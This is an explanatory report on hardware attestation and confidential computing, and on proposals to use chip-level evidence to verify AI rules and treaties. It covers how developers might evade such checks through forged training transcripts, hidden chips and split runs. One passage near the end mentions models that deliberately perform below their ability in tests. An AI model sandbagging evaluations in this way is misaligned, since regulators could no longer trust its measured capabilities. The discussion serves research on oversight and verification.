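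Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) protect a whole virtual machine, so existing programs mostly run unchanged. The customer has to trust an entire operating system, but one the customer has chosen.

| | Intel SGX | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area | Part of one program | A whole virtual machine | A whole virtual machine |
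| Software to trust, besides the chip maker's | The enclave's code | Everything in the virtual machine | Everything in the virtual machine |
| Measured at the start | The enclave's first contents | The virtual machine's first contents | The virtual machine's first contents |
| Measured later | Nothing | Whatever software adds to four extra registers | Nothing, unless the customer adds a virtual TPM |
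| Who certifies the signing key | Intel | Intel | AMD |

The processor measures a virtual machine's initial contents, which may be little more than firmware, so the measurement can miss the operating system that loads next. A virtual TPM can record the later stages, as in ordinary measured boot, but it normally runs in the hypervisor, where the cloud company could change its registers. According to Intel, Microsoft's Azure cloud uses a TDX environment to protect the virtual TPM. The customer first checks the processor's report on that environment, then uses the virtual TPM's registers to check the bootloader and kernel.

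AMD and Intel also sign their reports differently. An AMD processor derives its signing key from a secret in the chip and the version numbers of its firmware. A security update gives it a new key and certificate, so a processor still running the old firmware cannot sign as if it had the update. With Intel's TDX, a small SGX enclave from Intel signs the report, so TDX still depends on the older SGX.

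### How an Nvidia GPU proves what it is running

Large AI models run mostly on GPUs, so protecting only the main processor (CPU) is not enough. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Nvidia first supported confidential computing in its Hopper chips, which include the H100. For confidential computing, both Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, need a CPU with TDX or SEV-SNP, because the GPU joins a virtual machine that the CPU already protects.

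Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* states that the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host computer. Nvidia certifies the matching public key and runs a public web service that supplies the certificates.

When the server's operator switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU, the chip checks the firmware's signature and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset. The GPU also blocks the CPU and other GPUs from accessing its protected memory. It does not encrypt this memory, which is in the same package as the processor, so it can use the memory at full speed.

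Next, the driver (the software that operates the GPU) sets up a protected link to the GPU from inside the customer's virtual machine. The driver and the GPU's firmware use Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret key even if someone else reads all their messages. They then encrypt everything they send each other with this key.

The data usually passes through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the hypervisor can read but that holds only encrypted data. The hypervisor might still alter a message, so each one carries a check value that depends on the key and the contents. It might also record a message and send it again later. To detect this, both sides count messages and use the count in the encryption, so a repeated message has an old count and fails the check. A Blackwell GPU with a compatible CPU can encrypt the connection directly, which avoids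 the extra copying.

To request a report, the verifier sends the GPU a nonce, which the GPU signs together with measurements of its firmware and settings. The verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia and compares the measurements with a reference integrity manifest, Nvidia's list of correct values for each version. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service can do this and also check the CPU's report. Customers can instead run a verifier that Nvidia supplies, but it still relies on Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

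The driver lets programs use the GPU only after attestation succeeds, and the broker can then release the key to the model. The customer needs both reports because the GPU's report does not cover the program using the GPU. A customer who checked only that report would know that a genuine chip was in confidential mode, but not whose virtual machine was using it.

Large data centres also need to repair servers remotely. Most servers contain a small management computer that gives technicians access to almost everything in the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a GPU in confidential mode gives this computer only basic information about the chip's health. The GPU also disables a debugging port and the counters that measure its performance, since the counters could give clues about the customer's work.

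These protections slow the chips somewhat. In July 2026, Nvidia published tests of one large language model on its B300 chips, with different numbers of users and lengths of text. Confidential mode reduced the output per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of about 4% across the 14 tests. The figures are Nvidia's own and cover running a model, not training one.

### Work that needs several GPUs

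Confidential computing now supports work across several GPUs, although the number of GPUs and the protection between them depend on the GPU generation. Papers that rely on sources from 2024 and 2025 sometimes state otherwise.

| Generation | Most GPUs in one protected group | Are the links between GPUs encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 | No |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 | Yes |
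| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72, according to Nvidia | Yes, according to Nvidia |

On Hopper, a customer can give a protected virtual machine one GPU or all eight in a server. With all eight, Nvidia attests the GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Data travels between the GPUs unencrypted over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection, so someone who managed to tap NVLink could read it.

Blackwell chips have encryption hardware for NVLink, but Nertney and Mandakolathur described the eight-GPU mode in August 2025, before the software for it was released. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a respondent promised the feature for the B200 in a coming release, and a user later confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with the version 590 driver. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced in March that it was running the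 feature in production.

Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for both single and multiple GPUs, and its *Release Notes* add the B300. These pages cover a system that runs customers' programs in protected containers. The system requires all the GPUs in a server to go to one virtual machine, so the operator cannot divide a protected server between two customers.

Nvidia claims that Rubin combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single protected domain. The summary of an Nvidia talk at CC Summit (2026) describes it as a challenge to attest all these parts as one system. Independent tests would be better evidence than Nvidia's product pages.

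Training the largest models takes thousands of GPUs, far more than any of these groups contains. Each group can send its own reports, but the customer's software has to check all of them and encrypt the data that moves between groups.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced its Private Cloud Compute service in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. It originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. Apple owns these servers, so it is the possible adversary, and the user's phone acts as the verifier.

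In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple aimed to give its staff no special access that bypasses the privacy protections, even when they are fixing a serious fault. It also aimed to prevent an attacker from targeting one user's data without attacking the whole system.

Attestation alone would not give users much assurance here, because Apple also writes the software and controls the list of measurements a phone accepts. It could approve a version that records requests, use it for a day and then remove it from the list. To address this, Apple publishes the software and keeps the list in a public log where it can only add entries. Willison (2024) calls this the most impressive part of the design and quotes Apple's promise that user devices will send data only to servers that prove they are running publicly listed software.

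Logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. Say that there are four software releases with the hashes a, b, c and d. The log hashes them in pairs and then hashes the two results together to get one value, called the root:

root = H(H(a || b) || H(c || d))

A phone that receives a report with the measurement c needs only two more values, d and H(a || b), to calculate the root and confirm that c is in the log. With about a million releases, it would need 20 values. If Apple changed or removed an old release, the root would change.

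Adding releases also changes the root, so anyone checking the log needs a way to tell an addition from a deletion. When the log grows from four releases to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root joined to the root of the four new entries. Anyone who kept the old root can use this to check that all the earlier entries are still there. The log's operator could still show one log to phones and another to researchers, each internally consistent. To detect that, people have to compare the roots they receive.

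The log controls which servers can read a request. Each server sends a report that contains its measurements and a public key. The phone encrypts the request with a fresh key, then encrypts that key only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log. A server running unlisted software cannot decrypt the request even if it receives it.

### What a sceptical user can check

Few iPhone users will examine server software themselves, but they can benefit when researchers do. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16GB of memory. Researchers can use them to list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download the software and start it in a virtual machine. They can then run requests on demonstration models and use debugging tools to look for places where the software keeps or leaks data.

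This scrutiny has uncovered at least one flaw in the service's code, for which Apple paid a Sentry researcher $150,000, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026).

The researcher's copy of the software cannot show what is physically inside Apple's data centres. A real server and an imitation with a stolen or wrongly certified key could send the same report. For Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the accountants Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over the provisioning system for Private Cloud Compute from May 2025 to April 2026. An auditor can inspect procedures that outsiders can't see, but users then have to rely on the auditor.

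In June 2026, Apple announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), Apple records all the Google hardware in the service in a ledger that it can add to but not rewrite. A machine slipped into the data centre would not be listed. Parts of the system that could leak user data need attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's leaked key would not be enough to fake a server.

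Apple planned to introduce these protections gradually during the summer preview, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) also reported. The servers with Apple chips would keep running alongside Google's, and an updated security guide would follow later in 2026 (InfoQ, 2026). Until researchers have examined the finished protections, the evidence for the Google servers is weaker than for those with Apple chips.

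### Trust moves to the chip maker

Nvidia overstates its technology's protection when it claims that "not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. Nvidia certifies each GPU's identity, signs its firmware and publishes the values that a correct report should contain. If Nvidia signed firmware that copied customers' data and listed that firmware's measurement as correct, every check would succeed. Intel and AMD have the same power over their processors. A customer can refuse a particular firmware version but has no independent way to verify that an unfamiliar chip is genuine.

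A customer who uses a different verifier still depends on the chip makers. InfoQ reports that DigiCert, a company that issues certificates, provides attestation independent of Google's checks. This helps a customer who distrusts Google, but the reports still come from chips that their makers have certified.

The hospital is still better off than before. The cloud company has the server in its building but cannot sign the chip maker's firmware, and the chip maker can sign firmware but does not normally have access to the server. To read the records by misusing these powers, the two would have to cooperate, or one would have to break into the other's systems. The protection also depends on the cloud company being unable to extract the chip's secret key.

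The original version of Private Cloud Compute offers less separation, because Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the data centres. *PCC* (2024), an analysis by the security company Trail of Bits, concluded that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple could certify a key held outside a real server and use it to report a measurement from the public log, and the log would show nothing wrong. When the service runs in Google's data centres, Apple would also need false reports from other companies' chips to deceive a phone that checked them. But Apple also writes the phone software that decides which reports to accept.

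## The case for using attestation to check compliance with AI rules

A hospital that rents a protected server uses attestation to check on the server's owner. A regulator could likewise use it to check whether an AI developer obeys the law, and one government could use it to check whether another keeps a treaty. Researchers in compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips and data centres it needs, have proposed both uses.

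Proponents want attestation because a computation leaves no physical trace of its purpose. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a beneficial model and training one for criminals require the same hardware and differ at most in the code and data. An inspector outside the building can measure its electricity use and heat but learns little about what the computers are doing. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium. But they can test the uranium, whereas a finished AI model is a file of numbers that the developer can copy or hide.

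The simplest check would be for developers to hand over their weights, training data and code. They are unlikely to agree, because anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the data and code are trade secrets. Attestation might let them prove particular facts about a computation while keeping the rest secret.

Current AI rules do not rely on attestation. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States (under an order since revoked) and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them.

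### What a developer would have to prove

Different rules need different evidence:

| Claim | A rule that might need it | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|
| This code and data produced this model | A ban on certain training data | Workload certificate or training transcript |
| Training used this many operations | Extra duties above a threshold | The same, plus a count of all the work the chips did |
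| This model produced this output | Only tested models may serve the public | Workload certificate |
| This model got this test score | Safety tests before release | Attested audit |
| This chip is in this country | Limits on chip exports | Delay-based location check |

Proving what a developer did is easier than proving what it did not do. One certificate can show that a model passed a test, but to show that the developer has not secretly trained another model, an inspector has to account for all its chips.

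*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this larger task into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that the work a developer declares really happened, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips ran no other large jobs, and that there are no hidden chips. A developer who wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so strong evidence on three doesn't make up for poor evidence on the fourth. The paper's proposals cover only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months.

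### Workload certificates

A workload certificate is a statement, signed by a chip, that links the hashes of a job's code and data to the hash of its result. It extends ordinary attestation, which covers the software a machine loaded but not what that software went on to do. For one model, the certificates might look like this:

| Job | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Training | H(training code), H(data), H(starting weights) | H(finished weights) |
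| Safety test | H(test program), H(questions), H(finished weights) | H(score) |
| Answering a user | H(finished weights), H(prompt) | H(answer) |

The hash of the finished weights appears in all three rows, so a regulator can trace an answer back to the tests and the training data's hash without seeing the weights.

Baker and colleagues outline how AI chips could issue such certificates. The chips would use verified boot to run only system software that follows the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

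1. The developer loads a job and declares whether it trains or runs a model, and which parts of memory will hold the weights and data.
2. The system software compares the declaration with the code and with how data moves during the job. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights.
3. The system software runs the regulator's tests, or signs a record of the job so that the regulator can test it later in a protected environment.
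4. The chip signs the certificate.

The second step is the hardest. A developer could label a harmless set of numbers as the weights while the real weights sit elsewhere in memory, or hide a forbidden model inside an ordinary-looking output file. Baker and colleagues say preventing this still needs research. They mention an open-source tool that already issues a limited certificate, but it is much easier to design a certificate for honest developers than one that a dishonest developer cannot use to mislead.

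A developer could also delete an incriminating certificate. To make this detectable, the chip could count the certificates it issues and keep the count in storage that only its system software can change. Another defence is to add up the computing time that the certificates cover. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and says they ran continuously for 30 days, which makes 720,000 chip-hours. If its certificates cover only 600,000, it has to explain the other 120,000. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, Shavit's figure for an Nvidia H100, the missing hours would be enough for about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. That is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, though far below the EU threshold.

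The same accounting can support claims about what a company did not do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a firm that runs physical simulations on a large number of AI chips. The firm could combine a month's receipts into one statement that the chips did no AI work.

Developers can hide a job by overstating how much computing their declared jobs took. They might claim to have run a job twice, or submit code with useless steps that they never carried out. Inspectors could look for duplicate jobs and wasteful code, but Baker and colleagues consider padded code the hardest of these tricks to counter.

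### Training transcripts

Shavit's method requires less understanding of a job while it runs, because the chip saves occasional samples of its memory and inspectors interpret them later.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a piece of the weights, called a shard. The chip's firmware pauses the work at random moments, copies the shard to the owner's storage and records its hash. If the owner could predict the timing, they could swap in false weights just before each copy. The firmware keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.

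A shard contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on the whole history of the training, so it acts as a kind of fingerprint. The developer has to explain each fingerprint with a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order it was used, and copies of the full weights saved at regular intervals, called checkpoints.

Repeating the entire training run would cost as much as the original. Shavit borrows a cheaper test from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let developers prove that they had trained a model. The inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats only the training between them and compares the results:

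‖W′ − W‖ < ε

Here W is the later checkpoint the developer reported, W′ is the one the inspector obtained, and the bars denote the distance between them. The small allowance ε is needed because hardware noise makes two runs of the same training diverge.

To protect the developer's secrets, this happens on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer first gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript, and later loads the transcript itself into the cluster. The cluster checks the transcript against the hashes and reports only whether it passed.

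Replaying random segments works well against a transcript that is false throughout, but poorly against one with a single false step. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the inspector replays 20. If 100 segments are false, the chance of missing all of them is 0.9²⁰, about 12%. If only one is false, the chance of missing it is 98%. A developer could exploit this by joining two genuine training runs and presenting them as one, since only the join would be false. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest adding tests that need little compute and cover every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

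A transcript can also be false even though every segment replays correctly. For example, the "training" code might copy in finished weights the developer has hidden in the data. Researchers have found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning test, and Shavit thinks the regulatory version is harder still to secure. The developer knows the model's true history and may be willing to spend more on a false transcript than the training itself cost.

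Forgery would be harder if rules required developers to start each run from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short number, and to register hashes of their data and settings before training begins. A developer who has registered the data cannot choose it later to match a snapshot. But registering data in advance does not work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some kinds of reinforcement learning. Inspectors can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it supposedly saw last. Baker and colleagues report only limited experiments with these defences, so nobody can yet say how much a successful forgery would cost.

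### How many chips to inspect

Remote reports might be enough to deter most companies, but Shavit assumes a determined state could defeat the protections in chips it holds. His plan therefore adds physical inspections of a random sample of chips. An inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering, and evidence from one chip is enough to expose a forbidden run.

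The number of chips to inspect depends on how likely each one is to contain evidence. If the forbidden run lasts as long as the interval between inspections, Shavit's formula becomes

q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT))

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

where q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence and s is the number of chips to inspect. H is the size of the run in operations, a is the number of operations one chip does in a day, T is the number of days, C is the number of chips the owner has, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and p is the desired chance of catching the run.

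Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and the inspector wants a 90% chance of catching a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed Shavit gives for the chip, the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, or about 3,800 chips for 30 days, which is 3.8% of the total. With one snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% of those chips will save none. A random chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and an inspector who examines s chips finds nothing with probability 0.964^s. This falls below 10% at 63 chips, so the inspector needs to examine 63 a month, or roughly 770 a year.

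Small runs take much more work to find, as Shavit's figures show:

| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year, if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, if the owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| A projected model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| A projected model with 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

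These figures are slightly optimistic, because a snapshot from early in a run can't prove that the run went over the limit. The developer could have stopped before reaching it. The method can therefore be relied on to catch only runs that reach at least twice the limit, unless regulators set the limit lower to compensate. Spreading a run over more months barely helps the developer avoid detection, because the run uses fewer chips but goes through more inspections.

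Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide scheme would need. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the scheme would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The number grows in proportion to the stock of chips, so 50 million chips would require about 1,160 inspectors, still a small agency by government standards.

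### Checking where a chip is

Export controls depend on where a chip is, and a seller cannot rely on the buyer to report its location truthfully. In a delay-based location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it with its own key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. The signature identifies the chip. Because no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

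If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres if the signal went by fibre. But a smuggler might use a radio link, where signals travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the safe limit is 1,500 kilometres.

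The owner can add delay but can't remove it, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but never nearer. Slow networks and the time needed to compute the signature also make the chip appear farther away, so an honest owner may fail the test because of a poor connection. The server also has to be fairly close. To prove that a chip is on the near side of a border 300 kilometres away, the server needs a reply within 2 milliseconds. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

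Ansari summarises a study by Brass and Aarne, who estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They thought software could add the location check to chips in the near future, and that the H100 already has suitable protected hardware. The main weakness is that someone who extracts a chip's key can put a copy of the key in an approved data centre and use it to answer on time from there while the chip works elsewhere. The check also doesn't show what a chip is doing, so it is more useful for enforcing export controls than rules about training.

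### An attested audit in practice

Some of these ideas already exist as working software. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that tests an AI model without showing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the developer. Keeping the questions secret matters because a developer who knows them can train the model to pass. The system works as follows:

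1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. A protected environment on a rented server starts from published software and attests to it. The auditor and the developer each check the report, then send in their encrypted files.
3. The environment runs the test. It signs a record that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the score, and publishes the record in a public log.
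4. Later, a user sends a prompt to a model in another protected environment, which loads the model only if its hash matches the log. The user gets the answer with a signed record that links it to the prompt, the model and the score.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the system with Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared the results with those from unprotected machines.

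| | Protected environment | Ordinary server with the same number of processor cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The protected version cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary server and 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times for the GPU, but that figure compares the GPU with the ordinary server.) Protection slowed the work by only about 10%, and most of the difference came from running the model on a general-purpose processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with protected GPUs. Nvidia's later tests found an average loss of about 4%, which suggests the overhead could be much smaller.

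The environment had too little memory for the full model, so the audit covered a compressed copy. The system can attest that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The full model, run on the unprotected GPU, scored 7.5 percentage points higher, partly because it was not compressed. A regulator should therefore be cautious about applying a compressed copy's score to the model that the public uses.

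Everyone involved also has to trust Amazon, which supplies the protected hardware. Running the audit on several vendors' hardware would let each party choose which report to believe, but a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

Baker and colleagues mention another trial, in which the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used confidential computing for safety evaluations. Trials like these show that attestation can protect both sides' secrets. They are much weaker evidence that it can catch a developer who has months to prepare a deception, because the developers in these trials want the audit to succeed.

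### How close the methods are to use

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-related ways to monitor, verify or enforce AI rules. The ratings depend on how much development each one needs, and several fall into more than one group:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term (needs engineering but no basic research) | Attestation built on today's commercial chips, location checks in software, chip registries |
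| Requires R&D | Attestation that can resist a state, protected proof of what a job did, proof of training, counting operations on the chip |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties sign |

Attestation appears twice in the table because the word covers two very different standards of security. Cloud companies already sell attestation that protects customers from one another and from dishonest staff. A treaty would need attestation that works even when a government owns the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory. Ansari found that most of the methods a treaty would need are in the lower half of the table.

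The ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, not from a panel of experts. At least one of the reasons given for them is out of date. Ansari cites an older source to say that confidential computing does not work across several GPUs, but Nvidia now supports it for groups of eight. The rating for protected proof of a job therefore looks a little pessimistic, although the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs.

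Time is also a problem. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and another 4 years to get them into enough data centres. If work had started in April 2026, the chips would have come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, so it may be harder to get every manufacturer to include the mechanisms.

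### Evidence from outside the chip

In a July 2025 RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues treat attestation as one of six ways to check compliance with an agreement. They drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts.

| Layer | What inspectors would use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Workload certificates and attestation | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
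| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The best positions require redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements, with replays of declared work | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | A state can choose loyal staff |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
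| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Each layer is meant to cover all four checks alone, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. Attestation gives the most direct evidence, since the other five layers infer from outside what the chips did. But attestation depends on hardware that the suspect owns and perhaps designed. Baker and colleagues think current chips probably have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

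Inspectors can get taps and sensors from suppliers they trust and add them to existing chips. A tap on a connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so taps would have to take random samples. Taps also conflict with confidential computing, because the encryption between GPUs that protects a hospital's records would also prevent an inspector from reading the traffic, unless the developer shares the key or turns encryption off.

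The layers that rely on people need little new technology, so governments could start with those. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and any of them might have reported a violation. This protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people know what a company is training.

Baker and colleagues conclude that all six layers are plausible, but that a determined state could probably get around the first three until there is much more research and testing. They found a possible answer to every method of evasion they considered. Most of those answers are still only designs, and testing may reveal problems the designers missed.

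### Chips that nobody has declared

A chip outside the scheme sends no report for an inspector to check. This is a more basic problem than forgery, because even perfect attestation would not solve it.

A fairly small hidden stock of chips could reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At Shavit's figure for the H100's speed, about 1,300 chips could do it in 90 days. At 40% of that speed, it would take about 3,200. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, so a registry that overlooked about one in every 1,250 would miss enough chips to reach the threshold even at the lower speed.

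Shavit's remedy is to register chips where they are made. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors could count each factory's output and track every chip to its owner. Each random inspection would also test the registry. If an owner can't produce the chip with the requested serial number, someone may have moved or sold it. Large numbers of "lost" or "destroyed" chips would be a reason to investigate.

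This does little about chips that are already in use. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many lacked the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to add them later or even find the chips. Satellite images, electricity records and suppliers' invoices may reveal a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues point out that hiding one also creates risks for the owner. Satellites can't see an underwater data centre, but few companies can build one, and their staff might reveal it. Another proposal is to require licences for chips, so that hidden ones eventually stop working.

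Advanced AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell these apart from AI training on the chip. He would exempt some chips from saving snapshots until researchers found a way, so his guarantee covers only the chips that owners submit to monitoring.

Software that classifies jobs from their power use and network traffic might reduce the need for exemptions. Ansari reports 95% accuracy at identifying AI training in one set of data, but nobody had systematically tested the software against developers who disguise their work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests having the AI hardware supply the measurements, so that an owner cannot substitute those of another machine. This would not stop a developer from writing an AI training job to look like a weather forecast.

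### What a hash leaves out about training data

A hash can prove that a developer used one exact dataset, so a regulator can check a rule such as "train only on this approved collection" by comparing two hashes. Hashes work badly for a rule such as "do not train on genetic sequences of dangerous viruses". A developer could evade a list of forbidden hashes by changing one character in each file, and a regulator cannot tell what a large dataset contains from its hash.

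The regulator therefore needs a program that reads the data. The developer could load the dataset into a protected environment or a trusted cluster, which would confirm that the dataset's hash matches the one in the training certificate. The regulator's program would then search the data and release only "pass" or "fail". This would keep the data secret without requiring the regulator to take the developer's word for what it contains.

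The search program can still miss data it doesn't recognise. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could disguise biological sequences, for example by using a private code that the model learns to read. Another model may also generate training data during the run, so the developer never loads it as a file. Inspectors would have to examine data inside the cluster as well as the files that enter it.

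Testing the finished model avoids part of this problem. If the model can't help design a virus, it matters less whether a forbidden file was in the training data. But Schnabl and colleagues note that some models deliberately perform below their ability in tests. An attested audit would record the low score, and the regulator would still have to judge whether it reflects the model's real ability.

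### Splitting the work into smaller pieces

A developer can also stay under a limit by dividing a large job, as some bank customers divide a large payment to avoid a reporting threshold. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which someone could split the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, into 58 jobs of 10²² each. If the developer spreads the jobs over several cloud companies, none of the companies sees the whole run.

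Certificates could expose a developer who splits up a training run to stay below a threshold, if one inspector receives all of them. Suppose a developer trains a model in three stages of 4 × 10²⁴ operations each. Each stage is below the EU threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ is above it. Each later certificate starts with the same hash of the weights that ended the previous one, so the inspector can link the stages and add up their operations. The developer might change one weight between stages to break the link. Requiring every run to start from either verifiably random weights or weights with their own certificate would prevent this.

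Such a rule works only if cloud companies and governments share what they know. Several companies might also contribute chips to one forbidden run, so an inspection of any single company would find little. Shavit proposes sampling all their chips as one pool, but that takes many more inspections, and he thinks it would be practical only for the largest runs.

Developers can also train one model in several places at once. Ansari cites reports of startups that trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. The sites in one project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, so the traffic between them is harder to notice than the constant exchange within one data centre. Satellite images and power meters become less useful, but certificates and registered chips still work because they do not require the chips to be in one place.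 It was unclear whether this kind of training could keep up with the most advanced models.

A developer can even move work out of training. A smaller model may match a larger one if it uses more computing on each answer, such as by making many attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares a model that needs 10²⁶ training operations with one that might need only 10²⁴ because it does more work when people use it. Training transcripts would correctly show that the second model was below the limit.

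Regulators would then have to check how companies run their models as well as how they train them. Ansari rated 20 ways to do this and found that 15 already had a basis in commercial technology. They worked against ordinary users when the company running the model cooperated. None was adequate when a highly capable state ran the model itself.

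## Whose keys should an AI chip obey?

Workload certificates, training transcripts and location checks only produce evidence. By the time an inspector finds a false transcript, the forbidden model already exists, and a court or another government still has to decide what to do about it. Some researchers therefore want AI chips that stop working, or refuse certain jobs, without somebody's approval.

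A chip that reports and a chip that needs permission can use much the same cryptography, but they behave differently when the owner stops cooperating. If a data centre cuts its connection to the outside world, chips that only report keep working, though the missing reports give a regulator a reason to investigate. Chips that need permission stop when their current permission runs out. If a regulator signs the permissions, it can stop the chips by withholding its signature, but if it only receives reports, it needs some other power over the owner, such as a fine or a ban on buying more chips.

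*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* uses this difference in its discussion of abuse. It argues that chips set up only for verification would give governments no coercive power that they lack today, because a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. This is a little too reassuring, because reliable reports make any rule easier to enforce, including a bad one. Schoen's bank customers could lose their accounts without anyone locking their computers. But misusing reports, unlike withholding a signature, requires a government to take a further step, which the owner can see and perhaps challenge in court.

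### Offline licensing

Offline licensing is the simplest design for a chip that needs permission to run. A regulator holds the licence key, and a chip without a current licence stops working. The chip needs no network connection because the owner can load the licence from a storage device.

The US think tank CNAS (2024) proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was out of date, or if the chip needed an operating licence and had no current one. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposed adding the licence check to existing chips through a firmware update. Petrie thought these chips could support it within a year if they had certain fairly common security features.

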